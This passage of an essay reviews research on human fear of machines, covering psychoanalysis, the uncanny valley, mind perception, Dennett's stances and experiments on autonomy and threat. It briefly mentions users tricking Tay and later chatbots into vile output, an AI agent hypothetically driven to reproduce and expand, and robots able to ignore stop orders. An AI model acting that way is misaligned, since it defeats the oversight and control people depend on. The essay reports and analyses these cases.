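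In Tausk's account, the patient first notices strange changes in her body or thoughts, then feels that they aren't hers, then blames another person, and only then supplies a machine to explain how that person causes them. Natalija's machine was her own body, which she experienced as part of the outside world. At first its limbs looked natural, but by an interview a few weeks later they were only drawings on the lid. Tausk expected such a machine to go on losing its human features until it looked like the unintelligible apparatus that other patients described.

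The evidence for this sequence is thin. Tausk did not see all the stages in any one patient, and he admitted that Natalija's machine was a very rare variant. He also inferred from dreams that the machine stood for the patient's genitals, and worried that readers would accuse him of "levity or legerdemain" for offering this alongside the theory that it stood for the whole body.

Even if Tausk was right about Natalija, his theory would not explain why healthy people worry about machines. Her belief began with a change in how she experienced herself, which she later attributed to the machine. Someone who worries that a video app is shaping her opinions usually starts with the app, perhaps because she has noticed what it keeps showing her. She can open a new account, compare its recommendations and change her mind. Natalija explained away whatever might have corrected her belief. When her doctors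 disagreed, she concluded that the machine had deceived them, and by her third visit she thought it controlled Tausk as well.

The delusion and the ordinary worry can still sound alike, because patients base the machines they imagine on the technology of their day. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was tormenting him with an "Air Loom" that worked by gases. Tausk's patients spoke of X-rays and the cinema. A patient today may well speak of AI, but that is not evidence for or against the reasonableness of other people's worries about AI.

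### Ashamed of being born

The German philosopher Günther Anders described shame before machines that neither seem alive nor control anyone. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he recalled visiting a technical exhibition in California in 1942 with a friend he calls T. When the machines began to run, T. fell silent, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed of bringing such clumsy, outdated tools near perfect equipment.

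Anders called this "Promethean shame". Prometheus had come to stand for pride in what people can make, and Anders thought this pride had turned into shame. T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made, because engineers had designed every part of the machine for its job and nobody had designed him.

People also seem inferior, in Anders's view, because they are irreplaceable. When a light bulb burns out, an identical bulb takes its place, so in a sense the product lives on, but a person exists only once. Someone who judges himself by the standards of mass production will see this uniqueness, usually a source of pride, as a defect.

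Anders rejected the objection that people ought to be proud of good machines because people made them. He replied that most people did not make them. T. had built nothing in the exhibition and had no more reason to take credit for it than a passer-by has for a cathedral.

Shame before machines can lead to a loss of control, because people who think a machine is better than they are may let it make their decisions. Anders's own example is weak. He reported that during the Korean War the American government took a decision away from General MacArthur and gave it to a computer, but President Truman dismissed MacArthur after the two had quarrelled openly about strategy. The pattern is still plausible. A doctor who is embarrassed to disagree with a diagnostic program may approve its mistakes, even though the program does not seek authority and she can overrule it at any time.

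It is uncertain how common the shame is, since Anders inferred it largely from gestures like T.'s. Games are a useful test because the machine's superiority is beyond dispute. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the best human player now faced an opponent nobody could defeat. But chess programs have outplayed every human for about two decades, and more people than ever play chess, most of whom had no prospect of becoming world champion anyway. The shame may be strongest in people whose standing depends on being the best, or whose employer is about to compare them with a machine.

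### Mori's valley

In his short essay "The Uncanny Valley" (1970), the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori turned the uncanny into a hypothesis about design. He graphed how much people like a thing against how closely it resembles a human. People feel little affection for an industrial robot arm and more for a toy robot with a face and limbs. Just before full human likeness, affection drops sharply, then rises again to the level felt for a healthy person. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. One of his examples is an artificial hand that seems real until someone shakes it and finds it cold and limp. He argued that movement deepens the valley, so a walking corpse is more unpleasant than a still one.

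Mori offered his graph as advice to designers, who he thought should aim for the peak before the valley, but he made no measurements to support it. In Jentsch's account, an automaton gets more disturbing the more lifelike it is, whereas Mori thought a good enough imitation would stop being disturbing.

Later experiments found a valley, at least for faces. *Uncanny but Not Confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020) used 182 photographs of real robots and humans. The ratings showed a clear dip, but it lay nearer the mechanical end than in Mori's drawing. The study also recorded the mouse movements of 358 people as they sorted the faces into robots and humans, because a hesitant path across the screen is a sign of doubt. People hesitated over some faces, but this confusion did not explain which faces they disliked. That counts against a simple version of Jentsch's theory, although sorting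 photographs is very different from meeting a life-size figure in a dim room.

### Machines that seem to feel

In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that human-looking machines unnerve people because they seem to have minds. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear or joy. Gray and Wegner suspected that these machines unnerve people by seeming to have experience.

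In their first experiment, 120 people watched a short video of a robot's head, showing either its human-like face or the wires at the back. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy and thought the robot more capable of feeling. The impression that it could feel helped to explain their unease, but the impression that it could plan and act did not.

A face changes many things at once, so the second experiment did not use one. Forty-five people read about a powerful computer. One group read only that it was powerful, another that it could plan and control itself, and a third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. People found the computer with feelings the most unnerving. In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man, and the result was reversed. A man who could not feel was more disturbing than a normal man or one who could not plan.

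Gray and Wegner concluded that people regard feeling as essential to humans and out of place in machines. The second and third experiments had only about fifteen people in each group, and they don't show how much of the effect is due to surprise. A computer that plans sounds like a better computer, whereas a hungry one sounded absurd in 2012. If surprise is the cause, the unease should fade as people get used to machines that talk about feelings.

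Studies with larger samples have mostly supported the idea that describing a machine as having a mind can make it unsettling. Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind*, showed 92 people a virtual-reality scene in which two digital characters had an emotional and sympathetic conversation. They told viewers that either people or a computer controlled the characters, and that the characters either followed a script or acted on their own. Viewers found the scene eeriest when they believed they were watching autonomous AI. Everyone saw the same scene, so appearance cannot explain the difference. But the characters expressed feelings in every version, so the study cannot show whether autonomy would have been eerie without expressed feelings. Appel and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, separated the two by describing a robot as a tool, as able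 to plan or as able to feel. People found the feeling robot eeriest, followed by the planning robot and then the tool.

*I, Robot*, a set of three psychology studies with the same title as Asimov's book, focuses more on appearance. The studies had 55, 60 and 67 participants, mostly female students, who looked at photographs of mechanical robots, humanoid robots and androids that were hard to tell from people. They rated how human each robot looked, how much it blurred the difference between humans and machines, and how much it might damage people and their identity. The more human the robots looked, the more they blurred the difference, and this blurring accounted for the damage the students expected.

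In the second study, students who credited the mechanical robots with more feeling also tended to expect more damage from them (a correlation of 0.49), but for the androids the link was weak and could have been due to chance. The same students gave all the ratings in one session, so the studies cannot establish cause. Perhaps worried people more readily see both minds and dangers in robots.

Language models let researchers study the question without a face or a body. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. An AI wrote the replies, but they were labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. People found replies labelled as AI-written less empathic and supportive than those labelled as human-written, and felt worse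 after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This fits the idea that feelings seem out of place in a machine. But the studies did not measure eeriness, and people can find a machine's sympathy hollow without finding the machine frightening.

If Gray and Wegner are right, unease is a poor guide to which machines people might lose control of. Their participants were more disturbed by a computer that could feel hunger than by one that could plan, but a machine needs to be able to plan, not feel, to get around an attempt to stop it.

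### Lacanian readings of AI

Some recent writers have returned to psychoanalysis to explain AI, several of them drawing on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Lacan held that people become subjects by wondering what others want from them beyond what those others say. A child whose mother tells it to go and play may wonder whether she is being kind or wants to be rid of it. What the child can't find out becomes part of its unconscious life.

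In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, a talk given in Munich in May 2026, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek argues that a chatbot has knowledge but no knower, and that nothing in it wonders what the user really wants. He quotes the philosopher Alenka Zupančič, who doubts that ChatGPT wonders about this while it chats, whereas its users wonder what it really knows. In his view, users treat the chatbot as a hidden master, although the real master is the company or person who controls the algorithm.

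It is hard to see what could count against the claim that a chatbot is not a subject. Chatbots ask users what they mean and often guess at a purpose the user has not mentioned, but a Lacanian can reply that this is only more output. Žižek says it should be "accepted as an axiom" that there is no unconscious without a subject, and no experiment can refute an axiom. That is legitimate in philosophy, but it means the conclusion rests on Lacan's definition of a subject and not on anything people have discovered about chatbots.

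His claim about users looks easier to test, since researchers could ask them how far they trust what a chatbot says. But he adds that users know very well that the chatbot is not a master and treat it as one anyway, so users confirm the theory whether they defer to it or deny doing so. He could make the claim testable by saying what users would do if they did not see the chatbot as a master, such as checking its answers as often as they check a stranger's. His point about companies doesn't depend on Lacan's theory, and Marx made a similar one about factory owners.

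His conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds. He says in passing that a drive without a subject might dominate an AI agent, an unconditional drive to reproduce itself and expand. Such an agent would lack ends of its own in the subject sense but still have, in the agent sense, the kind of ends that people fear.

The philosopher Luca Possati (2023) edited *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence*, a volume on psychoanalysis and the problem of control. In his introduction, he calls the warnings of Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark alarmist and prefers the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the problem. Russell argues that people have to give machines objectives but do not know how to state their own objectives completely and correctly. Possati adds that unconscious processes influence both people and technology, so understanding those processes is essential to better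 control.

Russell's problem is real, and it is another case of the badly specified order. But people can fail to state what they want without having repressed it. Someone who asks a robot to fetch coffee quickly may forget to add that it should not knock anyone over. To show that the unconscious matters here, psychoanalysts would have to be better at predicting which wishes people leave out than someone who assumed ordinary forgetfulness.

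In the same volume, the Belgian anthropologist Paul Jorion draws on Freud rather than Lacan to discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after about sixteen hours because users had taught it to make racist and sexist remarks. Jorion blames Tay's lack of a personal history, and he predicts that an autonomous robot will be just as easy to corrupt unless its makers give it a moral sense that develops as a child's does in Freud's model of the mind. Companies have since trained chatbots on people's judgements of good and bad answers, without anything like a Freudian childhood. Users can still trick these chatbots into saying vile things, but it usually takes more effort than it did with Tay.

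## Why people see intentions in machines

Experimental psychologists have mostly set the unconscious aside and studied what a thing has to do before people describe it as wanting something. It doesn't need a face, a voice, or even a solid body.

### Triangles with motives

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard cutouts a little at a time across a lit glass plate and photographing each position.

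They asked the first group of 34 students only to "write down what happened in the picture". One student described shapes going in and out of a rectangle, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man. The men fight and the girl takes refuge indoors. The first man follows her, but she escapes with the second, and the first smashes up the room in a rage.

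A second group of 36 students was told to treat the figures as people, so their answers can't show that anyone does this unprompted. But the students agreed closely. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar, and half thought two men were fighting over a woman. Another 44 students saw the film backwards, and their stories varied much more. The second group's agreement therefore depended a good deal on the movements and not only on the students' imagination.

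Heider and Simmel tried to work out which movements led viewers to see actions and motives. When the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and the small one moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow. If the film runs backwards, the small triangle seems to strike the large one. When two things move in a line, viewers can't tell from the movement alone whether the one behind is chasing or the one in front is leading. A dog behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one seems to be following. Viewers also used context to infer motives. Most thought the disc went into the house to hide, because the triangles were fighting outside.

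None of this shows that the students believed the triangles had motives. One of them, who wrote about a "villain" and a "sweet circle", was plainly enjoying herself. The film's movements were also far from random. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary because they found a purely geometrical description too complicated. In a sense, the viewers did detect intentions behind the movements, but these belonged to the people who moved the cardboard.

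### Three causes of anthropomorphism

People can see a bully in a triangle, but they don't see anything similar in a stapler. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed a three-factor theory of when people attribute human traits to things.

One reason people see intentions in machines is that they use what they know about themselves to make sense of things they don't understand, such as a router. They do this more when the thing looks or moves like a person. Children do it often, but less as they learn about other kinds of things.

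People also see intentions in machines because they need to explain and predict what happens around them, a motive psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating a machine as if it had reasons is a quick way to make sense of it.

The last is the need for company. Lonely people are more likely to see human traits in their pets and gadgets. People made to feel lonely in experiments also described their pets as more human.

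The need to explain and predict matters most for the fear of losing control, but in 2007 it had the least direct evidence.

### Unpredictable gadgets

Gray and Wegner told people that a computer had a mind and measured their unease. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues varied how predictable a device was and measured how much people thought it had a mind.

Waytz and colleagues began with a survey. Among 49 students, those whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In another sample of 63, people with more computer trouble were also more likely to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires (0.34). But the malfunctions may not have caused these descriptions. People who don't understand computers, for example, might both have more trouble with them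 and describe them more fancifully. So the researchers then ran experiments.

In the first, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read that it would do one or the other. Participants were told to take the questions about the gadgets' minds literally. A similar experiment took place in a brain scanner. In another, museum visitors asked a robot ten yes-or-no questions, and it answered at random, with yes to two, five or eight of them. In the last, everyone watched the same videos of a robot, but one group had to predict its next action and earned a dollar for each correct guess.

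| Experiment | People | Average rating of the device's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of gadgets | 32 | Unpredictable 2.02, predictable 1.69 (scale of 1 to 7) |
| Gadgets, in the scanner | 23 | Unpredictable 2.73, predictable 1.58 (1 to 5) |
| Robot answering questions | 55 | Half yes 1.87, mostly yes 1.57, mostly no 1.26 (1 to 5) |
| Videos of a robot | 63 | Paid to predict 2.20, not paid 1.65 (1 to 7) |

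The results are consistent, and the video experiment is especially useful because the robot behaved identically for both groups. But the ratings were low on a scale where 1 meant "not at all", so most people in these experiments saw very little mind in any device. The museum result is also weaker than it looks, since the robot that said yes half the time reliably outscored only the one that mostly said no.

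The scans showed that unpredictable gadgets prompted more activity in a region at the front of the brain that people use to think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that people were using more than a figure of speech when they spoke of gadgets as having minds. But the researchers acknowledge that the same region is also active when people process rewards and wrong predictions, so the question remains fairly open.

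### Losing control first and seeing a will second

Waytz and colleagues called their gadgets predictable or unpredictable, but the written descriptions differed mostly in how much control the owner had. The owner of the programmable Clocky, for example, decides what it does. People rated their control over the predictable gadgets at 5.11 out of 7 and over the unpredictable ones at 2.85. An earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003) tested control more directly, using marbles that moved about. People who could not control the marbles described them in more intentional terms than people who could. However, the measure was only a count of words, and people with nothing to do may have talked more.

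If these experimental results hold up, having less control over a device can itself cause people to see slightly more will in it. In most stories about rebellious machines, the will comes first. In *R.U.R.*, for example, the robots acquire a will and people then lose control of them.

Epley gives an everyday example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. When a car won't start, the driver gives it a mind and gets angry with it, but nobody draws any conclusions about a car that starts. Harris (2020) argues that this helps the driver feel in control again, because she can blame the fault on a culprit and try to guess its next move. Waytz and colleagues found some support for this. They asked 42 people to write about a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, treating two as if they were human and the other two as objects. People felt that they understood and could predict the humanised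 ones slightly better, though the study didn't test whether they actually could.

A machine that really did work against people would leave them helpless, so people who see a will in a machine are not always reacting only to their own helplessness. The museum visitors, however, had poor evidence of a goal, because the robot's answers were random. When a machine has a goal, its next action tends to be harder to predict than the eventual result. The opponent of a strong chess program cannot say what move it will make next, but can be fairly sure that it will win. The visitors could not predict the robot's answers either, but they saw no predictable result that would suggest a goal.

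### A chess program predicted in three ways

Dennett distinguished three "stances" that an observer can take to predict what something will do. Suppose a chess program can capture an undefended pawn with its queen, but the pawn is bait. If the queen takes it, the opponent will trap the queen on the next move and capture it on the one after.

In Dennett's account, people who take the **physical stance** predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Suppose a chess computer's fan has broken, and its processor is at 90 degrees and getting two degrees hotter every minute. If the processor cuts out at 100, the machine will go dead in five minutes, whatever the position on the board. People usually take this stance when something has gone wrong. In principle they could work out every move from the state of the circuits, but the calculation would take longer than a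 lifetime.

From the **design stance**, people predict what a thing will do from how it is meant to work, assuming that it isn't broken. Someone who has read a chess program's code knows that it checks each of its moves and each possible reply, then adds up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. If its queen can take a pawn and no immediate reply captures the queen, taking the pawn leaves the program one point better off than any move that captures nothing, so the reader predicts that it will take the pawn.

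People who take the **intentional stance** toward a thing predict its behavior by asking what would be rational for it to do, given its goals and information. For example, a strong chess player who assumes that a program wants to win and can see a trap will predict that it won't take the pawn offered as bait.

Here the strong player predicts the wrong move, while someone who knows the code would predict the right one. But she can learn from the mistake without reading the code. If she still assumes that the program wants to win, but no longer assumes that it sees two moves ahead, she will correctly expect it to take the next piece of bait too. Against a much stronger program, her method is the only one of the three that anybody could use during a game.

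### When attributing a goal is correct

Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that, for Dennett, attributing goals to a program is correct if it helps people predict what the program will do. In a later essay, *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. Attributing this wish to the lectern correctly predicts what it will do, but he argued that it adds nothing to what we already knew. To be justified, an attribution must allow predictions that would otherwise be difficult or impossible. A driver whose car won't start may say "it hates me", but this fails the test because it doesn't help her predict whether the car will start tomorrow, as knowing that the battery is flat would.

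The main objection is that useful prediction does not establish a real goal. In the film of the triangles, a viewer who thinks the large triangle is a bully can correctly predict that it will follow the disc into the house, which would be hard to predict from the geometry. But the triangle is a piece of cardboard, and it behaves like a bully because Heider and Simmel moved it as they thought a bully would move. The cardboard would not have found a way round a ruler laid across the glass plate.

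Dennett could reply that the viewer has detected a real goal but attributed it to the wrong thing, since the behavior worth predicting is that of the two psychologists who moved the cardboard. This seems right, but it means that successful prediction doesn't by itself show whose goal it is. To find that out, someone has to remove the people who might be steering and introduce a new obstacle. The chess program still plays for mate when its programmer is asleep and its opponent makes a move that nobody has made before, so the goal operates in the program, just as the torpedo's goal operates in the torpedo.

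Some objectors will reject even this because they think a real goal requires something more inside the machine. They may mean a stored representation of the outcome, which researchers can look for. Those who mean awareness are using "own ends" in the subject sense.

### Two opposite errors

People can therefore mistakenly see goals in a machine that has none, as the driver does with her car. They can also mistakenly deny that a machine has goals on the grounds that it has no inner life. Descartes encourages this second mistake by denying that machines have purposes.

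The first error, seeing aims in a machine that has none, mostly wastes effort. A driver who pleads with the car could be charging the battery instead, and a manager who thinks "the system" is out to get him may never look for the outdated web page that is causing the trouble. The second error, assuming that a machine without desires can't pursue a target, is worse when the machine is dangerous. A captain may be right that a target-seeking torpedo is only circuits and has no interest in his ship, but if he therefore expects it to carry straight on when he turns, it can follow the ship and hit it.

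Both errors come partly from treating feeling and steering as one property. Psychologists do this too. Waytz and colleagues averaged people's answers about a gadget's intentions with their answers about its consciousness and emotions, so a person who thought Clocky had a goal but no feelings could get the same score as someone who thought the reverse. Their studies show that unpredictability raises the average, but they can't show how many people made the first error and how many had correctly noticed that some gadgets do things their owners didn't choose.

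### Chatbots and AI agents

Chatbots involve all three factors in the 2007 theory. They write like people, their answers are hard to predict, and they offer company at any hour to anyone who wants it. The theory therefore implies that people will attribute a good deal of mind to them, regardless of what goals, if any, they have.

Americans seem to have come to see AI as more human. In *From Tools to Thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over twelve months. They scored how human each metaphor was, with a thief, for example, being more human than a tool. The average score rose by 34% during the year. Using a metaphor doesn't show that someone believes it, and the score covers human qualities in general, not just intentions, but the sample was large and people chose the words themselves.

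Developers are responsible for some of this. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, use "anthropomorphism" for users perceiving human qualities in a robot and "anthropomimesis" for developers designing them in. The film of the triangles involved both, and so do chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, counted how often several leading chatbots showed behaviours such as expressing empathy or calling themselves "I". Most of the behaviours they looked for first appeared only after several exchanges. In a study with 1,101 people, the counts predicted how human the chatbot seemed to users. A company could therefore make its chatbot seem more or less like somebody with intentions without changing what it can do.

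It is less clear whether a chatbot's mistakes lead people to see more of a mind in it or less. Manhaes, Miller and Schroeder (2025), in *The Quasi-Creature and the Uncanny Valley of Agency*, argue that people find generative AI so frustrating because it is very fluent and then fails at something simple. They think this is more than a technical fault, and that users are dealing with a new kind of entity they don't know how to classify. Their paper is theoretical, and the three-factor account supports two opposite predictions. Erratic answers should make people feel more need to explain the chatbot, and so see more of a mind in it. But answers that no human would give should also make knowledge about people seem less relevant, which should have the opposite effect. To find out which effect is stronger, an experiment would have to vary separately how erratic the answers are and how inhuman the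 mistakes are.

People can also attribute specific intentions to machines, including hidden ones. When a stranger makes an unreasonably generous offer without explanation, people suspect an ulterior motive or an undisclosed risk. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent’s Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, note that earlier experiments found the same suspicion towards Nao, a small humanoid robot, though it was weaker than towards a person. This suspicion can be reasonable. If a shop has programmed its robot to offer a bargain with a catch, the customer is right to suspect a hidden motive and wrong only in attributing it to the robot instead of the shop.

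The customer's question is harder to answer for an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, because a motive could come from the company, the user's instructions, the training or another agent. What the agent writes about its intentions is weak evidence, since it learned to write from people who had intentions. Stronger evidence would come from blocking its usual route to an outcome to see whether it finds another, and then changing the instructions to see whether it still works toward the same outcome. Researchers have begun to run such tests to find out whether AI models have stable goals.

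## Experiments on why autonomous machines feel threatening

Only skilled researchers with access to an AI model can test whether it has stable goals, so most people judge machines from films, news stories and the products they use. Psychologists have therefore studied which descriptions of a machine make people feel threatened by it. Most of their experiments concern autonomy, a term they use for anything from working unattended to choosing one's own goals.

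### Realistic threats and threats to identity

Much of this research borrows from integrated threat theory, which the American psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan developed to explain prejudice between groups of people. The theory distinguishes realistic threats, to a group's safety, wealth or power, from symbolic threats, to its values and way of life. People in a small town might resent newcomers because they expect to compete with them for jobs, or because the newcomers have a different religion. Researchers who apply the theory to machines still ask about jobs, safety and resources, but they usually replace questions about religion or customs with questions about human identity, or what people think makes humans special.

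A factory robot that can weld is a realistic threat to a welder's job. A chatbot that writes a good sonnet may trouble a poet who thought only people could write one, even if it does her no material harm. Günther Anders's friend T., who hid his hands from the machines at an exhibition, seems to have felt a threat to identity.

The robot and the chatbot both follow instructions, so people can feel either kind of threat from a machine that is fully under control. To test whether control also matters, researchers have to keep the machine's abilities the same and vary how much control people have over it.

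### Robots that can ignore an order

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They presented the robots to one group as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to a second group as able only to follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. That group also disliked robots more and was more opposed to robotics research.

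The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition to robots and research, and realistic threats often explained more of it. This suggests viewers worried about their safety and livelihoods at least as much as about human uniqueness. But a mediation analysis cannot prove which reaction came first, and people who first dislike robots may then agree with any complaint about them.

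The word "autonomous" also covered two abilities in this experiment, working alone and refusing orders. A robot vacuum cleaner can work while its owner is out, but it still stops when she presses the button. The robots in the video could supposedly refuse orders too. If viewers were reacting to the ability to refuse, their reaction was fairly sensible, because a machine that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous than one that can't. Showing a third group robots that work alone but always obey would separate the effects of the two abilities.

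A machine's appearance can also matter. Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues showed people videos of robots that could supposedly outperform humans. Viewers found robots more threatening after watching an android than after watching a less human-looking robot with the same supposed abilities. Because the abilities were the same, the added threat seems to be to people's identity. However, viewers may also have assumed that a robot with a human body could take more kinds of human jobs.

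### Feeling in control during an encounter

In *Stay back, clever thing!*, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) invited 125 people to a laboratory to interact with a virtual reality character, which the participants believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The researchers expected people to feel threatened because of an immediate concern for their own safety and a more abstract concern about human uniqueness.

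People's sense of control in the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. The more threatened they felt, the more averse they were to the system. In the experiments with the Clocky alarm clock, people who had less control over a gadget saw slightly more mind in it, so a lack of control may make people feel more threatened and also see more mind in a machine.

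This study is weaker evidence about causes than the one with the robot videos, because everyone met the same character. It shows which people felt threatened, but not that autonomy was the reason. Fear may also have made people feel less in control, rather than the other way round. Being assessed is unpleasant in any case, and a comparison group assessed by a human psychologist would show how much of the discomfort was due to the machine.

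### An assistant called Corion

In stories, machines that act for themselves usually have feelings too, so it is hard to tell which trait alarms people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments designed to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In them, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information.

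The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room. It then decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. The Corion without autonomy stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day, while the Corion without sentience felt nothing.

Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements about harm, including that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations. Experiment 1 varied only Corion's autonomy and Experiment 2 only its sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, which produced four versions of Corion. Experiment 4 also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they clashed with ideas people already had.

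The table gives effects in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 would mean that the two groups' averages differed by half the typical spread of answers within a group. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the statistics that Pauketat and colleagues reported.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on expected harm | Effect of sentience on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied |
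| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | no reliable effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | no reliable effect |

In every experiment, autonomy increased the harm people expected, but only slightly. In Experiment 1 the difference was about half a point on the seven-point scale. Suppose we pick at random one person who read about the autonomous Corion and one who read about the other version. With an effect size of 0.28, the first would expect more harm than the second about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With the effect size of 0.11 found in the largest experiment, the figure is about 53%.

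Participants clearly understood the description. In Experiment 1, they rated the autonomous Corion 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other version 12. But the questions about harm concerned robots and AIs in general, and participants may reasonably have drawn few conclusions about those from one invented assistant. In the first two experiments, everyone also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Corion chose its own reading but still took orders, which made it less alarming than a robot that can refuse them.

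### Whether autonomy is more threatening than sentience

In Experiment 2, sentience increased expected harm about as much as autonomy had in Experiment 1. The participants had read nothing about Corion's autonomy, but those who learned that it could feel rated it about 37 points more autonomous. In Experiments 3 and 4, where the descriptions specified both sentience and autonomy, sentience had no reliable effect on expected harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may find a feeling machine threatening because they assume it will also act for itself. Some exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 support this.

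They also mention that timing could explain the change, since ChatGPT had come out by Experiment 3 and the news about AI was different. Repeating Experiment 2 today would help to decide between the two explanations. If sentience by itself still increased expected harm, timing would be a less likely explanation.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does. This conclusion depends mainly on Experiments 3 and 4. Their pooled analysis of all four experiments does not show it directly, because the analysis combines expected harm with six other outcomes, such as how much mind people saw in Corion. Across all seven outcomes, sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70).

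Autonomy likely matters more than sentience for expected harm, though this is not certain. Experiment 3 supports this claim well, since autonomy had a clear effect there and sentience had almost none. Experiment 4 is less convincing. The effect of autonomy was only just statistically significant and the effect of sentience was not significant, but the two effects could still be nearly the same size.

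People who read about the autonomous Corion expected more harm from AI, but they were also more inclined to say that robots and AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. In Experiment 1, the effect on views about how AI should be treated was 0.44, larger than the effect on expected harm. This result fits badly with integrated threat theory, a theory about prejudice that would predict less sympathy for a more threatening outsider. Perhaps people regarded the autonomous Corion more as a person, who might be dangerous but also has some claim to decent treatment.

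### Why more expected harm did not mean more support for bans

Participants also said whether they supported bans on advanced AI. Describing Corion as autonomous did not reliably change their answers in Experiment 1 (an effect of 0.12), Experiment 3 or Experiment 4. Describing it as sentient increased support for bans in Experiment 2, slightly reduced support in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4.

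This is surprising, because people who expected more harm from AI tended to support bans more (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58 across the experiments). Złotowski and colleagues had also found that supposedly autonomous robots increased opposition to robotics research.

The wording of the questions may explain this result. Of the three statements about bans, one concerned humans enhanced with AI and another the development of sentient AI. Neither ban would stop an office assistant like Corion from abandoning its work to read about the wind. Someone alarmed by Corion's independence might prefer a law requiring a reliable off switch, but a question about enhanced humans wouldn't measure that preference. The result therefore doesn't show that autonomy leaves people indifferent to regulation in general. People may also have settled views on banning technologies. A page about an invented assistant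 is unlikely to change those views, though a video of robots that can disobey might.

### Eerie machines and threatening machines

Gray and Wegner had found that a computer with feelings unnerved people more than one that could plan. This seems to conflict with the results about Corion, but the findings are compatible if eeriness and threat are different reactions, as Ernst Jentsch already thought.

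The researchers also asked different questions. Gray and Wegner asked how uneasy a particular computer made people feel, while Pauketat and colleagues asked what harm AI in general might do. A person could find a hungry computer creepy without expecting harm from it, or expect a scheduling program to put her out of work without finding it eerie. Sentience did not reliably increase expected harm when people already knew how autonomous Corion was, as it should have if eeriness were just a mild form of threat.

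The comparison is still indirect. Gray and Wegner's experiment with computers was small and predated ChatGPT by a decade, and the studies used quite different descriptions. In the study by Appel and colleagues, the ability to plan also made a robot somewhat eerie. A better test would be to ask the same people how eerie and how threatening they find the same machine, and then tell some of them that its off switch always works. If eeriness and threat are separate, those people should find the machine less threatening but about as eerie as before.

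Grundke, Stein and Appel ran two online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, comparing robots that detect people's thoughts with robots that detect their emotions. They expected the thought-detecting robots to seem eerier. Grundke reports in her dissertation that people did find these robots eerie and were less averse to the ones that detected emotions. She points out that people are used to others noticing how they feel, whereas nobody can read their thoughts.

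So eeriness may depend on how strange a machine's abilities are rather than on feelings as such. This case also shows why the two reactions are hard to separate. A machine that reads thoughts is very strange, but it is also a realistic threat because it could reveal secrets to an employer or the police.

### What fear scales measure

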